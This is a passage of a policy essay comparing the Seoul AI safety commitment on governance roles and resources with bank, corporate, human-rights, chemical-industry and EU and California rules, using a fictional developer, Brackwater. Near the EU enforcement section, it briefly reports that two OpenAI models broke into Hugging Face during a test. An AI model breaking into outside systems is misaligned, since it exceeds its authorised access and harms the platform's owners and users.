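The explanations vary a lot in quality. One company justified keeping a chair who was not independent on appointment by writing that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", but gave no reason for that conclusion. The FRC suggests five tests for a good explanation: it gives the background, makes a convincing case for the alternative, deals with any risks the alternative creates, indicates whether and when the company intends to comply, and uses language that an outsider can follow.

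If Brackwater, the fictional developer with no internal audit, had to comply or explain, it could write that the board considers the present arrangements appropriate, and readers would learn nothing. Or it could write that it has 300 staff, too few to keep an auditor busy, so the general counsel checks each release against the test plan. It could add that, because the general counsel also sits on the safety committee, an outside firm will repeat the check before the next release, and that the board will decide by June whether to appoint an auditor. Readers might still think this a poor arrangement, but they could ask about the outside firm and look for the board's decision in June.

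Even honest reports can omit the most important information, which is what changed as a result of the board's work. In 2026 the FRC found that companies too often described only what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided.

### A yearly declaration about controls

Provision 29 is the part of the Code that comes closest to a check on internal frameworks like those in paragraph VI. Under it, the board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a failure, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. For financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, the board should also declare whether the company's material controls, meaning its most important ones, were effective on the balance sheet date. It should describe any that weren't and what it has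 done or plans to do to fix them.

Under the older wording, a company could describe its review without reporting the outcome. In the FRC's 2023 sample, 84 of 100 companies reported carrying out a review, 69 reported on how effective their controls were, and only 27 covered all their material controls.

The new declaration still leaves boards a lot of freedom. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, a set of answers to common questions, each board chooses its own material controls, and most companies seem to have settled on 30 to 50. Companies don't have to list the controls or describe how they tested them, and the board decides whether to bring in outsiders to check. Auditors have to read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with what they know, but the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) on auditors' duties confirms that they don't have to test the controls behind it.

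Readers therefore have to rely on the board's declaration about a list of controls they may never see. The declaration is still more useful than a general promise, because later events can contradict a board's claim that its controls are effective. Companies will publish their first declarations in 2027, so nobody knows yet how candid the declarations will be. In the 2026 review, 92 of the 100 companies reported preparing for them.

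Under Provision 29, a company need not report a failure that it repaired before the balance sheet date, unless the failure became public. That is reasonable for accounts, where a company can correct an error before it publishes the figures, but it would work badly for AI developers. If Brackwater's release check failed in March and the company repaired it by December, the model that got through in March would still be in use, and Brackwater couldn't take back any weights it had published. A declaration modelled on Provision 29 would have to cover the controls on the day of each release.

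### What the Basel principles add for banks

Shareholders who accept a poor explanation mostly risk their own money. A badly run bank also puts depositors at risk, and sometimes the wider economy, so governments don't leave it to shareholders alone to judge explanations. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010, and the text is now a chapter, *Corporate governance* (2026), of the committee's consolidated guidelines. For retail banks in particular, the chapter ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors.

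Principle 6 is the closest to paragraph VI. Banks should have an independent risk management function, led by a chief risk officer, with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". "Sufficient" is as vague here as in the Seoul text, but the committee adds several paragraphs of detail.

To have enough stature, a chief risk officer should be a senior manager who takes part in decisions on strategy and new products. To be independent, the officer must not run any business that earns revenue, and should not double as finance chief or chief auditor. If a small bank has to combine roles, they should be compatible. On resources, the risk function should have enough experienced staff who are able and willing to challenge the business, and the board or its risk committee approves the officer's budget. The officer also has direct access to the board or that committee, reporting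 to it and meeting it without executives present when needed.

The same body must approve the officer's dismissal. The bank should then announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI developer could easily do the same, and outsiders would then have to guess much less about vacant safety posts.

A risk team with a veto over releases shares responsibility for every release it lets through. The Basel Committee also offers a partial solution to this problem. Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves loans, which makes it awkward for them to criticise a loan later. Some banks therefore let the officer block a loan but not approve one. A developer could do the same with models, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant releases. The solution is only partial because an officer who chose not to block a bad loan would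 still have to explain that decision.

New products get similar treatment to models in paragraph IV. A bank should delay a new product until it can manage the product's risks.

The committee's text has no direct legal force. National authorities apply it as they see fit, and the committee leaves its guidelines out of its monitoring of whether countries have adopted its binding standards. In practice, the principles carry weight because supervisors have access to the bank. Supervisors should read its internal papers, interview directors and staff, carry out examinations, and keep in regular contact with the heads of risk and audit. They might meet the full board once a year and its chair more often. If they find a weakness, they should be able to order changes to the bank's policies or board membership, set a deadline and, where necessary, impose penalties. Banks have a reason to cooperate,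 because a supervisor may rely more on a bank's own processes if its governance is sound.

A bank's supervisor can decide whether the risk team has enough resources by looking at the team's budget and talking to its staff. The public sees little of this, so depositors have to trust the supervisor's judgement.

The Basel committee drew on the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first published in 1999 and last revised in 2023. These principles are more general still, and they address governments and regulators more than companies. One calls for "timely and accurate disclosure" on all material matters but leaves each country to decide who must disclose what, and when. The principles do not bind companies directly but take effect through national codes and supervisory guidance. The Seoul commitments could work the same way if lawmakers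 borrow from them.

### Named responsibility after the financial crisis

The Basel Committee issued governance guidance in 1999 and 2006, but it did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Afterwards, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers to account because committees had taken so many of the decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. The UK responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force since 2016. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that had been lacking after the crisis.

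Under the part of the regime that covers senior managers, a bank needed a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior post. It had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and keep a map of the whole firm showing that someone was responsible for every important area. If the bank broke a rule, regulators could fine or ban the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, provided they could show that the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

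In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer at TSB in 2018, when the bank moved to a new computer system and locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly, and it did not have to show that he had caused the failure himself.

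Banks already had principles calling for clear allocation of responsibility, but those principles could not ensure that a bank named the responsible person to the regulator in advance, or that this person faced consequences if something went wrong. Personal liability also gives a manager who may one day have to defend the steps they took a strong reason to ask for more staff in writing, and gives the executive who refuses a reason to record why. This would create the record of refused requests that American prosecutors look for in compliance programmes, without waiting for a prosecution.

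The evidence on the regime's effects is encouraging but rather soft. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) draws partly on a survey of firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA concluded that senior people were taking more responsibility and that both firms and the regulator found it easier to hold them to account. About 95% of the surveyed firms thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour.

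Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered only 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of the 1,500 under the regime. A sample of 120 could be adequate if the firms are typical. The bigger weakness is that firms were reporting on their own behaviour to their supervisor.

Other studies have similar limits. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* rests mainly on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms and trade bodies, and the FCA did not present it as a full review. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Most of this evidence is self-reported by bankers. Banks also had to hold more capital over the same years, so it is hard to attribute any fall in risk-taking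 to one reform. Still, the modest claim that it became easier to identify who is responsible is easy to believe, since the regime forced firms to write it down.

DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a law firm's summary, lists less diverse recruitment among the regime's unintended consequences. At an AI developer, personal liability might discourage good candidates from taking the safety post, particularly if the chief executive could still overrule them.

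### Words and machinery

The table compares the four texts with paragraph VI.

| Text | Who is answerable | To whom | How often | Who checks | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph VI | The company, with no person or body named | Unstated | "Continuously", with no interval | Nobody outside the company has a duty to | Criticism, and possibly lost trust |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | The board | Shareholders | Every year, in the annual report | Shareholders and their advisers; auditors for some provisions; the FRC by sample | The company must explain a departure; shareholders can vote against directors; the FCA can act if the statement is missing |
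| Basel principles | The board and senior management, including the chief risk officer | The national supervisor | Regular meetings, more often at the largest banks | The supervisor, and the bank's own auditors | The supervisor can order changes and impose penalties, where national law allows |
| Senior Managers Regime | Each named senior manager | The PRA and the FCA | All the time, starting with approval before appointment | The two regulators, and the firm itself | A fine or ban for a manager who did not take reasonable steps |
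| G20/OECD Principles | Governments and regulators | Other governments, informally | At each revision or country review | International bodies that review countries' rules | An unfavourable review |

The older texts differ from the Seoul commitment partly in their wording. They identify who is answerable, set intervals such as "at least annually", and support the general duty with details that outsiders can check. Any signatory could adopt similar wording now, without a regulator. It could publish who holds each responsibility, as under Provision 14, and give its head of safety the same access to the board that a chief risk officer has.

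The other differences lie in the reporting, supervision and penalties that support the wording, and a company can't set up most of these alone. It can't oblige its competitors to report on the same day, appoint a supervisor over itself, or fine its own chief executive in a way that anyone would trust. These arrangements seem to matter more than the wording. The Basel principles and paragraph VI both rely on "sufficient", and they differ mainly because a bank supervisor can go in and inspect. But the arrangements also need precise wording to work. Nobody could count the companies that depart from "effective" in the way the FRC can count those that depart from a nine-year limit.

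Of the features of corporate governance codes, the Seoul signatories came closest to adopting "comply or explain". Their promise to give reasons for changes of approach resembles the "explain" half, but they have no common list of provisions to comply with. British companies all explain departures from the same provisions, so investors can compare one company's reasons for keeping a chair for twelve years with another's. A signatory explains only departures from its own earlier approach. A developer that starts with weak arrangements and never changes them therefore has nothing to explain, while one that starts with strong arrangements and relaxes them slightly has to justify the change in public.

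The signatories also lack readers who can act on their explanations. Under the Code, shareholders vote on every director each year. If a fifth or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should say how it will find out why, and publish an update within six months. An unlisted developer has no public shareholders to do this. Its private investors may see far more than the public does, but they have no duty to share it, and a research body like the Technology Innovation Institute has no such investors. A stock market listing would only partly fix this, since shareholders mainly care about the value of their shares, and a severe accident with an AI model would mostly harm other people.

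Banks are the better comparison here. The Basel Committee accepts that an unlisted bank may disclose less than a listed one, but notes that both can pose the same types of risk to the financial system. It says every bank should therefore publish at least some information each year, including how it recruits directors, whether it has board committees and how often the main ones met. Any AI developer, listed or not, could publish the equivalent on one page, stating which body reviews releases, who sits on it, and how many times it met before the latest release.

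## What open-worded standards led to in other fields

Regulators made the corporate governance codes usable by adding detail to their general wording. That doesn't prove the general wording was a mistake, since lawmakers and industry bodies often leave wording open on purpose. Studies of the results in human rights, chemical manufacturing and employment law give some idea of what to expect from paragraph VI.

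### Why open wording can be the better choice

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule defines a duty in advance, for example by banning factories from dumping a listed chemical. A standard, such as a duty to dispose of waste safely, leaves someone to decide afterwards whether a particular factory met it.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to do the research first. Standards usually cost more to enforce, and more to follow because everyone has to work out what the words mean for their own case. Which is cheaper therefore depends largely on how often the question comes up. If thousands of factories face the same choice every day, one well-researched rule is cheaper than thousands of separate judgements. If the choice is rare and every case is different, the research may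 be wasted.

On this test, paragraph VI looks like a good candidate for a standard. Twenty companies have agreed to it, they vary widely in size, and each makes only a few major release decisions a year. Their methods also change fast. Anthropic had rules setting a three-month testing interval and a fixed 1% of compute for elicitation, and it dropped both in October 2024. If the signatories had copied either rule into the Seoul text that May, they would all have committed to a practice that Anthropic abandoned five months later.

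Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, made a similar point in the UK government's press release on the day of the announcement, praising the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Hadfield's praise is better evidence, because a company has an obvious interest in loose terms. But Hadfield also warned that the public and government leaders can't see enough to assess the risks, and listed increased transparency among the commitments' merits. Paragraph VI lacks much of that transparency, since it is flexible about arrangements that outsiders mostly can't see.

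The argument for flexibility also doesn't cover every word of paragraph VI. "Sufficient" probably has to stay open-ended, since nobody in 2024 could have known how much computing power a safety team would need in 2026. But a requirement that every company name the employee who monitors its thresholds would not have become outdated. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is decided before or after people act, so a rule set in advance can be very simple.

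### What goes wrong when nobody fills in the meaning

In his comparison, Kaplow assumes that an adjudicator eventually applies the standard to what people did. Paragraph VI has no adjudicator, so each company has to do the work the drafters avoided in 2024 and decide what the standard requires. Outsiders can't easily correct that decision because they don't know what a bigger safety team would have cost or what the company gave up by not having one.

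Open wording also hurts sincere companies. A developer that spends heavily on internal governance can't show that it has done more than the promise required, so it gets little more credit than a rival that wrote a two-page policy.

Rost (2026) makes the harshest version of this criticism in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost graded six arrangements for governing AI on a four-step scale, using Bovens's definition of accountability. Rost rated the voluntary commitments of AI companies, including those made in Seoul, as "failing" because the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Rost rated American regulation of medical devices that use AI as "strong".

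That description is broadly right, but the grade is less informative than it looks. Rost's test for accountability requires an independent forum and a record of enforcement, so almost any voluntary pledge would fail it. The ratings are also one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges. Rost's claim that there is no external verification is too strong, since Anthropic has an outside reviewer check its procedures and METR has published assessments based on the company's internal data.

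Defenders of the commitments can reply that open-worded promises are often an early stage in developing standards. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the same press release that the commitments would speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Other fields have also started with open-worded promises, and their experience gives some evidence of whether this happens.

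### Human rights: a duty very like paragraph VI

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011 as soft law that applies to every company. Under Principle 19, companies should assign responsibility for addressing harmful impacts to "the appropriate level and function", and ensure that "budget allocations and oversight processes enable effective responses". This wording is close to paragraph VI's "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but "enable" makes the purpose of the budget clearer. A budget that can't produce an effective response fails Principle 19, just as it would fail to be "sufficient" under the middle reading.

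According to the commentary on Principle 14, smaller companies may have more informal processes, but a small company that can cause severe harm needs measures proportionate to that harm. This would apply to a developer with sixty staff and a frontier model.

The principles became easier to check when outsiders wrote scoring criteria for them. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) assesses about 100 companies in high-risk industries. Its indicator C01, on responsibility and resources, has four elements, each worth a quarter of a point. The table lists each element with the nearest equivalent for an AI developer and what the fictional Brackwater could truthfully publish.

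| The company publishes | Equivalent for an AI developer | What Brackwater could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Which senior manager is accountable for human rights decisions | Which executive answers for paragraphs I to V | The chief executive decides on releases |
| How it assigns day-to-day responsibility across departments | Who tests models, sets thresholds and withdraws a model | Its chart of decisions, including the head of deployment safety |
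| How it allocates resources and expertise in its own operations | Staff and computing power for safety work | 18 safety staff and 10 units of computing power |
| How it does so in its supply chain | Arrangements with outside testers and cloud providers | A contract with its outside testers |

Brackwater would score full marks even if its post of head of deployment safety were still vacant and it had released its last model with four of 14 planned tests unfinished. Companies earn marks on this indicator by describing their arrangements, and the scorers use only public documents. *Documenting Business Respect for Human Rights* (2020), a study of Danish companies that used the same indicators, explicitly warns that the results reflect documentation and not behaviour.

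Even on this generous measure, many companies did badly. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Clear responsibility and capacity building is key for translating commitments into action* reports that in 2023, twelve years after the UN adopted the principles, 77% of the 110 companies in the benchmark had a clear commitment to respect human rights, but only 50% disclosed how they assigned day-to-day responsibility for it. WikiRate's *Responsibility and resources for day-to-day human rights functions*, a record of individual scores, shows that the mining company Vale met none of the criteria for assigning responsibility and resources in 2023. Another WikiRate entry shows that the energy company Eni met all of them.

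The Alliance also found that companies which both assigned responsibility and trained staff for their particular roles scored 150% better on the whole benchmark. This is weak evidence that assigning responsibility improves conduct, because both practices count towards the total score and a company that writes thorough reports will probably do well on every indicator.

According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* for 2026, 80% of companies improved on the previous round, and the share whose boards review human rights strategy rose from 47% to 75%. The other 20%, including several former leaders, stagnated or got worse. Only 10% of all companies assess whether their business model itself creates human rights risks.

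A much larger sample shows the same gap between arrangements and action. The OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct?* (2026) examined the public disclosures of the 10,000 largest listed companies. On average, they disclosed 45% of the policy and management practices that the OECD looked for, 25% of the practices for identifying harm, and about 20% of those for preventing or repairing it. The OECD suggests that companies may naturally start with policies and act later, that policies may simply be easier, or that company reports tend to leave out evidence of action. If the first explanation is right, the gap should shrink with time. Signatories could make the same argument about paragraph VI, but it becomes less convincing every year.

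A company can also keep its written policy while cutting the staff and budget needed to carry it out. In April 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit, asked 54 leading American companies about their human rights teams. The Centre's *Retreat or respect?* reports that only 13 answered. Five of them had cut staff, and the other eight had kept or increased theirs. Three had cut budgets, one of them by 40%. Thirteen companies that chose to answer can't represent American business, and those that had made deep cuts may have been the least willing to reply. But the Centre also found that many companies appeared to be keeping their written commitments, so someone who read only the policies would have missed the cuts.

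### How the UN principles hardened

The best reply to critics of open wording is that the Guiding Principles didn't remain purely voluntary. By January 2021, courts and similar bodies had applied them often enough for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2021) to compile an overview. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish plans for preventing human rights abuses, and a French court has since found the cosmetics group Yves Rocher liable under it for harm linked to its operations in Turkey.

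Turning voluntary principles into law didn't immediately improve internal governance. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Responsibility from the top down* describes a review, conducted between September 2019 and August 2020, of 103 plans that companies published under the French law. Only a quarter gave specific details of how the company would carry out or monitor the plan, and one in five mentioned oversight by the board or an executive committee. The reviewers concluded that lawmakers who want board oversight have to ask for it.

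Later figures give more reason to think that law helps. Cole (2026), in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, reports that American companies averaged 34.1 out of 100 for human rights due diligence in the 2026 benchmark, against 51.8 for companies from five European countries. Stricter European rules are one possible reason, but investors and customers in Europe may also expect more. Legal requirements can also be weakened. The EU adopted a directive on due diligence, then removed several of its main provisions and greatly reduced the number of companies it covers.

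The most useful method to borrow for judging AI developers is to turn a general duty into a few yes-or-no elements that anyone can score. This takes few resources, and outsiders can do it without the companies' permission. Scorers should also check whether the arrangements affect decisions. *Leadership and Governance Indicators* (2026), from Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on the UN principles, includes whether leaders bring the human rights team's insights into decisions and suggests meeting records as evidence. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the minutes of its last release meeting, which would show whether the head of testing spoke and whether anything changed as a result.

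This hardening may not transfer as well to AI. Workers and communities can often tell when a company has harmed them, and they can complain, sue or talk to journalists. Their cases gave courts something to decide and lawmakers a reason to act. A frontier model slightly over a threshold may injure nobody for years, leaving no one to bring a case that would establish what "sufficient" means.

### Chemical plants: a pledge without sanctions

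In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of general principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. It began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members assessed their own progress without outside checks.

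Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not they belong to the programme. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996 to compare members' plants with those of non-members, adjusting for plant size, industry and the toxicity of releases. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

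The companies in such a comparison chose whether to join, so something else about them might explain their slower progress. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using characteristics that made a company likely to join but shouldn't themselves affect its pollution. With data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. Their estimate depends on having picked the right characteristics, but it is in the same direction as the earlier study's finding.

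The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, also from 2013, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, or roughly three accidents a year for every hundred plants. The programme, period and lack of sanctions were the same, so open wording can't by itself explain why the programme failed on pollution.

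A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Managers who already wanted fewer accidents could use the programme's codes to prevent them. If that is right, paragraph VI should work best where a developer would suffer directly from its own failure, such as the theft of its model weights. Evidence from AI companies doesn't clearly fit this explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies weakest on their commitment to protect model weights, although companies also have good reason to keep their security measures quiet. The pollution result is the more worrying precedent for risks that fall mostly on strangers, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon.

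The American association later began to require independent certification of members' management systems, so a member can no longer simply declare that it has one. The data in both 2013 studies end in 2001, before that requirement, so they can't show whether it helped. As with ISO/IEC 42001, though, certification doesn't guarantee good results, and a company with a certified system can still run a dirty plant.

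Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study with the Seoul signatories. King and Lenox had data on thousands of plants and many non-members, and a law made everyone report the same quantity. Most leading AI developers have signed, so the comparison group would be a handful of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and developers have no common measure of risk to report. The commitment's failure could therefore go undetected for much longer than failure did in the chemical industry, where the first good evidence took about a decade to appear.

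### Employers and the law on discrimination

The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin. The original act didn't define discrimination and gave employers little idea of how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how they worked out what to do. She surveyed 346 organisations across the country to find out when each had created an equal opportunity office or written anti-discrimination rules, and modelled what made them do so sooner or later.

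Edelman found that organisations responded to the unclear law by creating visible structures, such as offices and rules. Organisations closest to government tended to move first. As the structures spread, people came to expect them of a law-abiding employer, and others adopted them for that reason. Edelman called the structures symbolic, meaning that they showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Managers had wide freedom to design them around their own interests, so employers partly determined the content of the law that was meant to restrain them.

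*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of structures such as grievance procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the procedures worked.

Something similar could happen with AI safety. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers now rely on them. If regulators come to accept a risk committee as proof of good governance, the companies that designed the committees will have decided what the duty means. Outside raters can unintentionally speed this up. The OECD found that 68% of the measures used by firms that rate companies on environmental and social matters track inputs, and only about a third track outcomes. An indicator like C01 similarly gives marks for structures.

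AI companies' safety frameworks are easier to check than the employers Edelman studied. The law in her study covered far too many employers for anyone to examine individually, but a few researchers can read every safety framework that exists, and people at METR and SaferAI have done so. However, nobody can sue under paragraph VI, whereas an employee who thought the grievance procedure was a sham could.

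Edelman's findings also did not show which structures, if any, made a difference, and a later study bears directly on paragraph VI. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, combining a survey of each employer's diversity programmes with the workforce figures employers must file with the federal government. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains came where the employer had made someone responsible, through a dedicated manager, a committee or a plan with goals, and the other programmes also worked better in those workplaces.

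That is probably the best evidence from any of these fields for the idea behind "assigning roles, responsibilities". The employers weren't randomly assigned to programmes, so those that appointed a diversity manager may have been keener on diversity to begin with, though following the same workplaces over time removes some of that problem. Diversity managers could also be held to account for results, because each year's filing showed how many women and Black employees were in management. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is its dated list of planned and finished tests. If a safety lead had no such record to answer for, they could hold the post for years and nobody could tell whether it made a difference.

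## How later AI rules word the same duty

Since the Seoul summit, lawmakers have addressed the subject of paragraph VI again, mostly in more specific terms. The EU has the most detailed text. California and New York have passed laws that let the state enforce a company's published safety framework, and Chinese developers have made their own voluntary pledge.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as major accidents or loss of control over a model. The Act doesn't specify how companies should organise themselves to do this. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of that detail.

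Under Commitment 8 of the code, companies commit to "defining clear responsibilities" and "allocating appropriate resources" for managing systemic risk. This is close to paragraph VI's "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". They also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, which paragraph VI doesn't mention.

Measure 8.1 divides the responsibilities into four, much as the three lines model does. A company can allocate them to suit its structure. Under the code, a company that adopts the arrangements in the middle column below, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have met the measure.

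| Responsibility | Arrangement that earns the presumption | Simpler version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk processes | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership, meaning management of the risks and of the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to their managers | The same |
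| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance to the board that the processes are adequate | A chief auditor or similar, backed by internal audit and, as appropriate, outside auditors | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

Brackwater, the fictional developer with 300 staff, fares differently under the code than under the three readings. Its chief product officer chooses the safeguards while also shipping the products, which looked doubtful on the middle reading. The code expects this arrangement, provided another executive with no product duties monitors the work. Brackwater could give that job to its general counsel. The vacant post of head of deployment safety is still a failure, because ownership includes responding to serious incidents. The lack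 of an auditor might not be a failure if Brackwater's turnover and assets are low enough for the simpler version.

Commitment 8 gives no one the power to stop a release. The code therefore includes the independent challenge and audit required under the demanding reading, but not the veto.

Under Measure 8.2, the resources a company allocates must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. A company that gives its safety team too little computing power can't make up for it with a large staff. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation, so they share responsibility for any shortage with the safety team.

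Measure 8.2 requires resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". Seoul's "to do so" instead ties resources to the company's own promises and to the basic steps in paragraphs I to IV. A developer with a dangerous model and an unambitious safety framework could have enough resources to carry out that framework and still fall short of Measure 8.2.

The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This is very close to the middle reading of "sufficient". The definition still gives no number, and a company could argue that "necessary" sets a maximum as well as a minimum.

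Measure 8.3, on risk culture, gives some checkable examples, though it sounds the softest of the three. They include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who takes well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company does not breach the measure merely by never surveying its staff.

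The Seoul text left unclear whether the published framework has to cover internal governance. The code requires a company's framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or mitigate the risks.

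In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the EU published a legal analysis of Commitment 8, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It focuses on Measure 8.1, because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist for companies. Measure 8.1 is the most detailed measure, and its detail raises questions of its own, such as which bodies count as independent, while a duty only to have "sufficient" resources contains fewer phrases to ask about.

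### Who signed the code, and what the AI Office can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists nine of the twenty Seoul signatories as having signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so signing it may not yet have any practical effect for some of the nine. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). None of the Seoul signatories from China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates is on the list.

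Signing the code gives a company a convenient way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but doesn't guarantee it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only harmonised standards can create a legal presumption of conformity with the Act, and none yet exist for general-purpose models. The EU has also deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so Commitment 8 binds only the companies that sign.

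The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) sets out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

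On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional requests about their duties under Article 55, which Commitment 8 elaborates. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its authority to demand information is the largest practical difference from the Seoul commitment, under which nobody can require a company to say who monitors its thresholds.

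The office's power to ask companies for information does not ensure that it will ask in time. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. After OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Benifei objected that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

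Martino Lena has a deeper worry, that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. If a company decides when testing is finished, its testers will always appear to have had enough time and chips. An inspector would need the original test plan to check whether they really did. The code helps a little, because companies must record key decisions in their risk work and show them to the AI Office on request.

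### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer institutes "internal governance practices" to ensure that its risk processes are carried out. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material modification" or require any particular roles or resources.

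A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also bars the company from misleading people about whether it is following its framework. A company that describes a risk committee in a published document can therefore face legal consequences if the committee never meets.

The weakness of California's law is that it mostly holds companies to what they wrote. If Brackwater wrote that "the chief executive decides on releases after hearing from the safety committee", it would comply by doing that. If it had promised the head of evaluations a veto and then ignored the veto, it could be fined. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Brackwater to promise less. The middle reading of paragraph VI has the same problem.

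SB 53 also covers fewer companies than the Seoul text. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework. These thresholds are much easier to apply than the Seoul definition of frontier AI. But they can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and a leading model could fall below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient.

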